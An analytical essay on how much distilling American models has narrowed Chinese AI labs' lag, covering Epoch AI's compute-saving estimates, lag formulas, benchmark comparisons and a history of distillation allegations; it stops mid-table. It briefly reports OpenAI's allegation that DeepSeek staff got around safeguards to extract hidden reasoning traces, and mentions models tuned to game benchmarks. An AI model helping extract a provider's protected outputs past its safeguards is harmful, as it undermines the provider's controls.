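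A few months is near the bottom of Chhabra's range of 3 to 12, although Chhabra meant the whole lead and Lambert meant one skill at a time. The difference matters less if the lead consists mainly of new skills. In February, Lambert thought Claude was much more valuable as a teacher of agentic work than earlier versions had been of anything, and expected this advantage to fade within months as other models caught up. But American labs keep moving into new domains, and a follower can distill again in each one. Distillation could then become nearly useless for mathematics and still take months off the lag in whatever the frontier labs have just learned to do.

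Lambert also concedes that paying for a rival's outputs can make up for scarce chips. He says it is far easier to get into a banned service than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up. The Olmo 3 team used millions of hours of chip time, much of it on a government supercomputer, to generate synthetic data. A follower that buys its examples doesn't need that chip time. Lambert still doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training.

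Kevin Xu, an investor whom Lambert quotes, gives a different reason for leaving the labs alone. He thinks distillation may be a crutch that keeps them from learning how to lead, and that taking it away would give America a short-term advantage but might make them stronger competitors later. His argument assumes that losing distillation would set the labs back at first, which fits poorly with the view that distillation explains little of their catching up.

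## The case that the gain is real but has not been measured

Some researchers accept that distillation helps Chinese labs, perhaps a great deal, but think nobody knows how much. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. In May 2026 Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, responded that he had seen no good quantitative analysis of distillation's role in that gap.

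The lag is much easier to track than the gain from distillation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models take to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Neither number measures how much the lab learned from a rival.

Some accusers try to infer distillation's effect from how far Chinese models lag American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025. It argues that independent innovation explains this less well than a repeated cycle in which labs distil each new American model and then release their own. Without distillation, it says, America's lead "might be far larger than seven months." Epoch AI guesses instead that the gap in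 capabilities has changed little because the gap in computing power has changed little. The steady lag fits both explanations, and "far larger" doesn't specify how much of the lead distillation has erased.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay comes closest to measuring the gain, but in computing power rather than months. It describes three ways a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power could keep up: inventing better methods, copying its rival's methods, or using its rival's models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the gap remains tenfold.

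Epoch doubts that invention favors the follower, because the leading labs also have talented researchers and can run many more experiments. Copying can work quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. That team didn't train on AlphaFold's outputs, so a lag of only several months is possible without distillation. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. Distillation is more one-sided, since only the follower has a stronger rival to learn from.

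Epoch estimated the gain from DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models by asking how much pretraining compute a model would otherwise need to match their scores. Distillation was equivalent to a severalfold increase in pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and to an increase of several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems.

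Part of this difference may come from the way the calculation works. Suppose that scores on a test normally rise by $s$ points with every tenfold increase in compute, and that distillation adds $d$ points. The compute-equivalent gain is then

$$10^{d/s}$$

Suppose distillation adds 12 points to a model's test score. If scores on that test normally rise by 4 points with each tenfold increase in pretraining, the gain is equivalent to 1,000 times more pretraining. If they normally rise by 16 points, it is equivalent to less than six times more. A teacher model therefore looks very valuable on any test that more pretraining barely improves.

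The comparison may also overstate the teacher's contribution. The Qwen models learned to reason at length from R1's outputs, but a capable lab could have trained its own model to do this by reinforcement learning. The saving should be measured against what the lab would otherwise have done, and it could then be much smaller.

The result is more relevant in one respect than Epoch suggests. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 written examples, and a follower can get text of that kind from a commercial service. Epoch, in a note to its essay, instead describes the experiment as distillation in the original sense, with access to the teacher's full probabilities.

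### Evidence from broader sets of tests

Because the two tests gave such different results, Epoch looked for cases where a model kept its abilities across many tests. It calls this evidence "shoddy" too.

One case is Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's model, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. A common approximation for the compute used in training is

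$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For models of equal size, a sixfold saving in tokens is therefore about a sixfold saving in compute. Epoch treats six as an upper bound, because distillation was only one part of Olmo's recipe and the other parts presumably helped.

That bound is uncertain. If the models in the comparison also learned from teachers, as Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models did, the sixfold figure leaves out whatever they gained from it, and the full benefit of having a teacher could be more than sixfold. The token count also leaves out the computing the Olmo team used to generate synthetic data.

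Epoch's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from the full-sized ones. Their speed makes it plausible that they have several times fewer parameters. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch concedes that this figure makes the small models look better than they are, since they do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI can also see every probability its own teacher model assigns, which makes this distillation easier than anything a Chinese lab can do with Claude.

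A follower could probably collect enough text. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, at about 5,000 tokens each, come to 4 billion tokens. Epoch calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much, although MiniMax may not have trained on all of it.

Epoch "weakly" guesses from all this that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. A threefold saving would let a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute work as if it had three-tenths, and a fivefold saving as if it had half. Savings could be much larger for a lab that cares about only a few narrow skills.

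### Four caveats

Epoch's first caveat is that small students lose much of their teachers' ability, and more on some tasks than on others. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% of its score on GPQA. The version with 1.5 billion parameters kept 86% and 47%. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

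This is not much of an obstacle for the leading Chinese labs, whose best models are very large, but it makes the estimate harder to apply to them. Epoch's evidence comes from fairly small models catching up with much larger ones, while Moonshot is trying to get a very large model to the frontier. The saving at that scale could be quite different.

Epoch also warns that distilled models may be "benchmaxxed," or tuned to do well on particular tests. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse at recalling facts. If distilled models are tuned this way, the saving is smaller than it appears, because Epoch infers it from test scores.

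Another caveat is that American companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers, which would shrink the gain whatever its present size. The last is that a follower would still have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, as the skeptics also argue.

### Why compute does not convert directly into months

Even if the several-fold figure is right, it does not measure how much of the American lead distillation has erased, mainly because the final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI examined three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs used less than half of the research and development compute at each. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

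Suppose the final training run takes 30% of a lab's research compute, and distillation cuts that to a fifth, or 6%. The lab's other work still takes 70%, so the lab needs 76% as much compute as before. A fivefold saving on the final run is therefore about a 1.3-fold saving overall.

Distillation might also reduce the need for experiments. If so, followers should devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. Epoch found that MiniMax's share fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, and considers three companies too few to settle the question.

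Savings in a single stage of training need the same caution. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba reported that distilling its large Qwen3 models into small ones took about a tenth of the chip time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. The teacher can score every token the student writes, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. But Alibaba used probabilities from its own teacher model, and the saving applied to only one stage.

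To turn a saving into time, we also need to know how fast the follower would have improved anyway. Let $g$ be the factor by which its effective compute grows each year, counting both additional chips and better methods. If compute is all that holds the lab back, a $k$-fold saving is worth

$$12 \times \frac{\log k}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

The growth rates below are only illustrations:

| Overall saving | Worth, if effective compute grows 4× a year | Worth, if it grows 10× a year |
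|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2 months | 1 month |
| 3× | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5× | 14 months | 8 months |

These results range from 1 to 14 months, wider than the 3 to 12 months implied by Chhabra's remarks. Someone who accepts Epoch's guess could therefore agree with either Chhabra or the skeptics, depending on how much of the saving applies outside the final run.

Factors other than compute also hold a lab back. Epoch points out that a follower who instantly understood a rival's new method would still need a training run of perhaps three months, during which the rival would move further ahead. A distilling lab must also wait until the teacher is available. It might then use its savings to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner, and release it on the same day it would have released a weaker one.

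The leading labs may have better data on this. In the September 2026 podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert and Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, discussed whether distillation explains the Chinese labs' position. Earlier in the conversation, when they were discussing how AI speeds up AI research, Denain said a lab's pretraining team might track "compute multipliers," which the lab would then combine with intuitions about how different teams' work adds up. If Denain is right, even people with internal measurements need some guesswork to predict how good the finished model will be.

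Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times the AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and workers. Distillation makes a good model cheaper to train, but a lab still needs chips to run it. If Parrack is right, a Chinese lab could match an American model's scores and still leave much of the American advantage intact.

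### Homegrown and American-derived ability

Tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down to give safety work more time, without a deal with China. They divide the sources of Chinese models' capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and the other channels from America.

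The division matters because two followers with the same lag could respond very differently to an American slowdown. Suppose both are six months behind when the American labs stop improving their models. A follower that depends on its own research could catch up in about six months and then pull ahead, while one that depends mainly on distillation would slow down as it ran out of new things to learn from the American models. We can't tell from the present lag alone which kind of follower we have.

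The two parts are hard to separate in practice, because a Chinese lab that trains on DeepSeek's outputs may be learning indirectly from Claude. Counting only the lab's own exchanges with Claude would then make it look more independent than it is.

Tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation among the US-derived sources because of its "plausibly significant influence" relative to how fixable it is. This is a reason to act before anyone has measured the effect. If a provider can block most distillation easily and with few drawbacks, it hardly matters whether the benefit is two months or ten. The size of the benefit becomes important when the countermeasures have serious drawbacks, such as making models less useful to paying customers or requiring the government to sanction foreign companies.

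## What the gap would have been without distillation

People who argue about how far Chinese labs would have lagged without distillation often imagine different counterfactuals, so their estimates can disagree without any of them being wrong.

### Which world without distillation?

Chhabra's figure of 18 months is the lead America would have if Chinese firms had never distilled its models. Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes a different claim, that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially if the labs lost access to those models now.

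A lab that loses access tomorrow keeps the models it has trained, the examples it has stored and the graders it has built, so its lag grows only as it trains new models without distillation. A lab that never had access would have gone years without distillation, but it would also have had those years to build its own supply of data. So the answer to Chhabra's question could be large and the answer to Millidge's small. An estimate for a cutoff also needs to specify the time since the cutoff, because the effect may be very different after three months than after two years.

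The gap would also have depended on how many labs went without distillation. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, released in preview the same day, scores 150.2. If Moonshot alone had gone without distillation and its model had scored five points lower as a result, the best Chinese score would have fallen by at most 1.4 points, because Alibaba's model would have taken the lead.

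Moonshot might not have lost the full five points either, because it could have trained on the outputs of Chinese models that had learned from Claude. If every Chinese lab had abstained, Moonshot would have had no such models to learn from, and no rival could have taken its place. China as a whole could therefore have lost much more than one would guess from looking at a single lab.

People disagree about which of these cases is realistic. Chhabra says that virtually all of China's leading labs distil American models. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to a growing narrative that the entire country distils. Anthropic had accused only three of the many labs there. If only a few labs distil, then without distillation China would have been no further behind than its best lab that doesn't distil.

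Text from American models also reaches Chinese labs without any campaign to collect it. People post answers from ChatGPT and Claude on web pages, and labs gather these pages with the rest of the web, which is called contamination. To exclude contamination too, we would have to imagine a world in which hardly anyone had published text from American chatbots. That world is relevant to how much American models have contributed to Chinese ones, but less relevant to a decision about blocking accounts, since blocking them wouldn't remove this text from the web.

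Finally, an estimate requires an assumption about what the labs could use instead. Possible substitutes include human experts, the student's own attempts, and American open-weight models. In December 2026 the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, and Raschka found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score about six months earlier. If American companies closed their paid services to every Chinese lab, the labs could still download a teacher about six months behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro already scores higher than Ergo overall, so Moonshot might gain little from it, but a weaker lab could gain a lot.

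### Learning in both directions

American developers also build on Chinese models. The American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital. Sequoia also cites a count in which the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

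Distillation has a gross and a net effect on the lead. Suppose that without it, a Chinese lab would score five points lower and an American lab that had learned from the Chinese lab's open models would score one point lower. The gross effect is five points, but the net effect is four, because the American lead would grow by only that much.

For the lead held by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the two figures are probably close. Sequoia's examples are application companies and developers of open models, and a startup that builds a product on Qwen doesn't improve Claude. The leading American labs are more likely to borrow methods. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models leading again?"), Qi (2026) says they keep absorbing Chinese ideas about efficiency. But Chinese engineers might have had most of those ideas without distilling an American model, in which case the ideas would exist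 with or without distillation.

The net effect could be much smaller for American open-weight developers. Sequoia describes abilities passing from American closed models to Chinese open ones, and then to Western companies that may lawfully train on the Chinese models. Without distillation from the closed models, both the Chinese models and the American models trained on them would be weaker.

### From index points to months

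Once we have chosen a counterfactual, three quantities determine the answer:

$$\text{months erased} = \frac{D(1-r)}{b}$$

$D$ is the number of index points the follower's best model would lose if it had no teacher outputs and nothing replaced them. $r$ is the share of that loss that substitutes would recover, and $b$ is the number of points the frontier gains per month.

Suppose the follower's best model scores $S$ today. Without the teacher, it would score $S - D(1-r)$. The frontier took $D(1-r)/b$ months to go from the lower score to the higher one, so the follower would be that many months further behind.

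Every value in the table below is invented:

| Case | $D$ | $r$ | $b$ | Months erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | a third of a month |
| Middle | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

In the middle case, the model would lose five points, substitutes would recover half of them, and the frontier would take two months to gain the remaining 2.5. The inputs in the other rows are not extreme, but the high answer is 24 times the low one. Between those rows, the loss $D$ and the share that substitutes fail to recover each vary by a factor of four, while the speed of the frontier varies by a factor of only 1.5. Measuring $b$ perfectly would therefore still leave most of the uncertainty.

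The formula gives the change in the follower's lag on a particular date. The delay in reaching a particular score is slightly different, because it depends on how fast the follower improves. The two are equal if the follower improves at the same rate as the frontier, as the best Chinese labs roughly have.

#### The speed of the frontier

$b$ is the easiest of the three inputs to estimate because it requires only public scores and release dates, but it is still easy to get wrong. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, which suggests that the frontier gains 2 points a month. But Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which scored 150.0 and 158.2 and came out eight and a half months apart. That is a gain of about 1 point a month.

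The discrepancy arises at least partly because the four-month figure counts near-ties as catching up. Epoch's stricter figure of six months gives about 1.3 points a month. Using a rate of 2 points a month instead of 1 would roughly halve the estimated number of months erased.

The speed also has to be measured over the period when the frontier was passing through the scores in question. Raschka's figures for December 3, 2026, which use a different index, show how much this can matter. A model with Ergo's 323 points was 177 days behind the frontier, and one with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points was 93 days behind. If distillation added those 14 points to Kimi's score, it erased 84 days of the gap. But the frontier rose from about 337 to 368 points in the following 93 days, roughly twice as fast as before, so dividing the 14 points by this more recent speed would give only 42 days.

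#### The loss and the substitutes

The most direct way to measure $D$ is to train matched models with and without a teacher's outputs. This experiment would be most useful with models the size of the leading Chinese ones, and over more than one generation, because the accusers argue that the gains compound from one generation to the next.

A value of $D$ can be hard to interpret because index points have no natural meaning. As a rough guide, when Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Five points is also well within the uncertainty of a single score. For example, Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A matched experiment can be more precise because both models take the same tests and much of the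 error cancels out.

The best evidence on $r$ comes from labs that choose not to distill or lose access to the models they distill from. It would also help to know how long a Chinese lab takes to get equivalent examples from experts, and how much of its teacher data it could replace by running its own models for longer.

The formula can also be run backwards, to convert an estimated lag in months into the model scores it implies. Chhabra's higher estimate is that without distillation, the Chinese labs would have been 18 months behind in July 2026, at the frontier of January 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini that month, and it scores about 142 on Epoch's index. Chhabra estimates the actual lag at six to nine months, which puts the labs at the frontier of October 2025 to January 2026, when the best models scored roughly 150 to 154.

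On Chhabra's figures, distillation added about 8 to 12 points to the best Chinese models after allowing for substitutes. If substitutes would have recovered half the loss, the full loss, $D$, must have been 16 to 24 points. The top of that range is about the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. A loss that large is possible, particularly if gains carried over from one model to the next, but a good experiment should be able to detect it.

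### Different tests, different lags

The actual lag is also uncertain because it depends on the tests. Epoch AI's average, published in May 2026, was four months, a month longer than its earlier measurement, when the average gap was about 7 points. Its *Open-weight models* page lists longer lags on particular skills, with 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

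*How far behind are open models?* found a larger difference between public and private benchmarks. It covers 17 benchmarks and divides the scores on most of them into steps of five percentage points. At each step, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not available to download. Limiting the comparison to Chinese open models barely changed the results from mid-2024 onward.

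The private figure may be somewhat too high. Researchers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have helped its models reach high scores sooner. But developers practise on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks even when they haven't seen the questions, so the lag in ordinary work could be even longer than the private figure.

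Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is among the shortest estimates of the lag. It uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page describes as an estimate based on item response theory. This method estimates test difficulty and model ability together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that.

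The lag also depends on the starting date. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 27, while its weights were still private. Counted from then, the lag was 56 days. The November date shows when the public could download such a model, but the October date is a better guide to what Moonshot could build. Raschka notes that labs may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, which applies to the American labs too.

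A model can lag by only a few months and still trail by many points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older, but scored 51 while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, scored 60. The 3.4 months are how long GLM-5.2 took to reach GPT-5.4's level, which the best closed models had already passed. The time Chinese labs would need to match Fable 5 could not be measured until one of them did so.

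#### A change of index

Before Artificial Analysis revised its main index in October 2026, its page for Kimi K3.1 Pro listed a score of 55 and a rank of fourth out of 215. Artificial Analysis (2026) then added harder tasks in coding and scientific research, and for the first time based most of the index on tests with private questions or hidden answers. Kimi's score fell to 46, below five models from Anthropic and OpenAI and one from Google, so it ranked seventh at best. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12.

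Qi reports that by early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. The revision caused only part of that fall, because American companies had released several strong models in the meantime.

Artificial Analysis counted Kimi as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that the best two models people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5. Yet one of them, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the new coding test, 28% to 25.7%. The overall gap therefore depends heavily on how much weight the index gives each skill.

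The drop in Chinese models' scores after the revision could have several explanations. Distillation may have taught the models to pass public tests without giving them the underlying skill, Chinese labs may have trained on leaked test questions, or the models may simply have been weaker at the research and coding tasks that Artificial Analysis added. The company changed the tasks and the secrecy of the questions at the same time, so its totals can't separate these explanations. It had already added private tests in September, also to prevent gaming.

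A point on the old index does not equal a point on the new one, so the growth from 3 points to 12 does not mean that the lag quadrupled. For the same reason, $D$ and $b$ must come from the same version of the same index. Dividing a loss measured on public mathematics problems by the frontier's speed on private coding tasks would give a meaningless number of months.

### Why the shares need not add up

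Qi names algorithmic innovation, efficient engineering and distillation as reasons for China's rapid catching up, and says that outsiders cannot yet determine what distillation contributed to each lab's models. Even with perfect information, the shares of progress credited to factors such as distillation, chips and talent might not add up to 100%.

Distillation's share of a lab's progress is hard to isolate partly because its effect multiplies with the effects of other factors. Suppose skilled researchers, smuggled chips and distillation each triple a lab's effective computing power, for a combined multiple of 27. Removing any one of them cuts the multiple to 9, a loss of two-thirds. By this measure, each accounts for two-thirds of the lab's effective computing power, and the shares total 200%. If the lab's score rises by the same number of points with every tripling, each factor accounts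 for a third of the points gained, and the shares total 100%.

Shares measured in points or months can also fail to add up when one source of progress can replace another. Suppose a lab can get good training examples either from Claude or by running its own model many times on smuggled chips. Losing either source would set it back only one month, because it would rely more on the other. Losing both would set it back six months. Adding the separately measured effects would therefore account for only two of those six months.

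In other cases the sources of progress reinforce each other. Epoch AI notes that some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save proportionally more computing power as training runs get larger. A talented researcher is then worth more to a lab with more chips. Distillation is too, since a lab needs chips to use what it extracts. If we estimate how much progress would be lost by removing each source separately, the losses can then add up to more than the total progress.

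The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides credit among the sources of progress so that their shares total 100%. It adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. The division looks fair, but a government can't use it to predict what would happen if it stopped distillation and left everything else alone. The government would need to estimate the lag with only distillation removed, even if that figure and the corresponding ones for chips and talent add up to more or less than the whole.

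## Allegations from 2023 to 2025 and the proof offered for them

Any estimate of how many months of a rival's lead distillation erased assumes that the follower trained on the rival's outputs. Such accusations date back to March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the first prominent one was against Google.

### Bard and the ShareGPT conversations

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Days later, The Information reported that Jacob Devlin, a well-known AI researcher at Google, had resigned because the company was training Bard on ChatGPT's replies. Google had allegedly taken the replies from ShareGPT, a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023). Before resigning, Devlin had warned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the Bard team appeared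 to rely heavily on the ShareGPT conversations.

A Google spokesman, Chris Pappas, replied that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT." When The Verge, a technology news site, asked whether Google had ever used such data, Pappas would only refer back to that statement, BGR reported. Both the accusation and the denial would be true if Google had used ChatGPT data and since stopped, which is what one of The Information's sources said, according to Thurrott.

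The allegation relies on accounts from people who worked at Google. They were well placed to know, but Devlin went straight from Google to OpenAI, so he soon stopped being a neutral witness. Nobody has established whether Google trained Bard on the conversations or, if it did, how many it used.

If Google did copy ShareGPT, OpenAI could not have detected it from its own records. Google could download the conversations without opening an account, so the records would have shown only ordinary people chatting with ChatGPT.

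### ByteDance's Project Seed

The evidence against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is better because it comes from the company's own files. In December 2023 Alex Heath of The Verge reported on leaked documents about Project Seed, ByteDance's large language model project. ByteDance had used OpenAI's service at nearly every stage of development, including training and evaluation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*. Employees had discussed on the company's internal messaging platform how to disguise evidence of this through "data desensitization." They also regularly used up their access allowance, Fudzilla reported.

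OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account and began an investigation. Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) reports that ByteDance denied breaking OpenAI's terms and said it had put safeguards in place that April. ByteDance told AI Business that it had used the service "to a very limited extent" (*TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*).

ByteDance didn't deny using OpenAI's models, but it disputed how much it had used them and whether this broke the rules. In their messages, employees planned to disguise the use, which suggests they didn't think the rules allowed it.

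The documents reveal less about how much ByteDance gained. Evaluation need not involve distillation, since a lab can compare its model's answers with GPT-4's only to see how far behind it is. Using up an allowance may not mean heavy use either. We don't know how large the allowance was, so we can't tell whether ByteDance collected thousands of replies a day or millions.

### Grok, and Musk's testimony

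That same month, people noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes replied as if it belonged to OpenAI. The Hindu reported that it declined one request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy." The Daily Dot printed another reply, in which it gave OpenAI's support address to a user who wanted to report a problem.

Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said this was an accident. He said the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and xAI had picked some up when it gathered training data. He said the team was hugely surprised to discover this.

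The Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026) reports that on April 30, 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to help build its own models, and that the technique was distillation. This is the only sworn admission among the cases from this period, and the company that distilled was American.

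Babuschkin may still have been right in 2023 despite Musk's testimony, because xAI could have absorbed OpenAI's phrases by accident at first and distilled on purpose later. In that case, the people who suspected xAI because of Grok's odd replies would have been right about the company, even though deliberate distillation did not cause those replies.

The trial was also poorly suited to showing how much xAI had gained. Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from its original structure, and the jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not depend on how many replies xAI had collected or how Grok would have performed without them.

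### The accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and users soon found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Many took this as a sign of distillation. But DeepSeek, like xAI, had trained its model on web text that included many ChatGPT replies, which could also cause the mistake.

A rough calculation shows how little such a reply proves. Suppose someone thinks at first that DeepSeek is as likely as not to have distilled ChatGPT on purpose. Suppose also that 80% of models distilled from ChatGPT would sometimes claim to be ChatGPT, and that 40% of models that had only read the web would do so. After seeing V3 make the claim, that person should put the probability of deliberate distillation at

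$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

These percentages are invented, and the first may be too high. A lab that collects replies on purpose can easily delete every mention of ChatGPT before training, and ByteDance's employees seem to have planned something similar. If most labs did this, a model that called itself ChatGPT would be more likely to have picked up the name by accident.

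#### OpenAI's evidence

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, whom President Trump had just appointed to oversee AI policy, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Sacks was describing OpenAI's evidence, so his statement is not an independent source.

According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing their hidden reasoning traces. If DeepSeek did this, it took the material most useful for training a model like R1.

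Bloomberg reported at about the same time that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in the fall of 2024. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it had a stake in the matter. But its suspicions predated R1's release, so they did not begin as a way to explain away the Chinese model's surprising success.

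Sacks also predicted that American labs would spend the next few months trying to prevent distillation, and that this "would definitely slow down some of these copycat models." Google stopped showing the full reasoning traces of its Gemini models, probably for this reason, according to Interconnects. The American lead on Epoch AI's index widened again during 2025, which is consistent with Sacks's prediction but also with faster progress by the American labs. The defenses can't have been very effective, given the millions of exchanges Anthropic reported in early 2026.

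In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded in a report that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation. The committee cited a statement from OpenAI, which alleged that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. The committee's conclusion carries some official weight, but it depended heavily on OpenAI's own account.

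OpenAI made further accusations in its February 2026 memo to the same committee. According to Wildeford and Bearman's summary, OpenAI reported finding attacks designed to recreate the whole process of training a model. Such attacks would go well beyond copying answers, because they could include help with reinforcement learning. OpenAI described its findings but did not publish the account records, so outsiders could not check how it had linked the accounts to DeepSeek.

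### DeepSeek's answers in peer review

DeepSeek gave its most detailed reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1, probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web text, including any written by AI.

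DeepSeek's fuller statement on the base model appears in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies how transparent AI companies are about their models. DeepSeek said it had trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. Some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers," but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added any in the last phase of pretraining.

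DeepSeek could have given all these answers truthfully and still distilled an American model another way. Its denial to the referees concerned reasoning examples from OpenAI, but Google's Gemini had been showing its reasoning for a time. The statement about web pages and e-books covers only pretraining. R1's later training also included examples of writing and general conversation, which DeepSeek took from the data it had used to fine-tune V3.

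A lab can also train only on web pages but use a rival's model to choose them, which is close to the filtering that OpenAI alleged. And DeepSeek says that it licenses some data from outside suppliers, who might have used ChatGPT to write it. None of this is evidence that DeepSeek did these things. DeepSeek says that its own models did much of the work, with V3 polishing the reasoning examples and judging answers, and the older V2.5 writing tests for programming problems.

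DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so the referees could not check the denial directly. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought the results of other labs' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's method showed that it probably worked well enough without them.

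Tunstall's argument is about whether DeepSeek needed OpenAI's examples and leaves open whether it used them. The first question matters more for estimating how many months distillation took off OpenAI's lead.

### How much R1 gained from worked examples

DeepSeek's paper contains better evidence on this than the company's denial. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the V3 base, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

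R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make a better product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand worked examples in a more conversational style. DeepSeek says people and other language models produced these examples by rewriting R1-Zero's correct answers. It then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on a broader set of examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

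The table gives the scores, in percent, of R1-Zero and of R1 after each of its four stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first examples | After reinforcement learning | After broader examples | Finished R1 |
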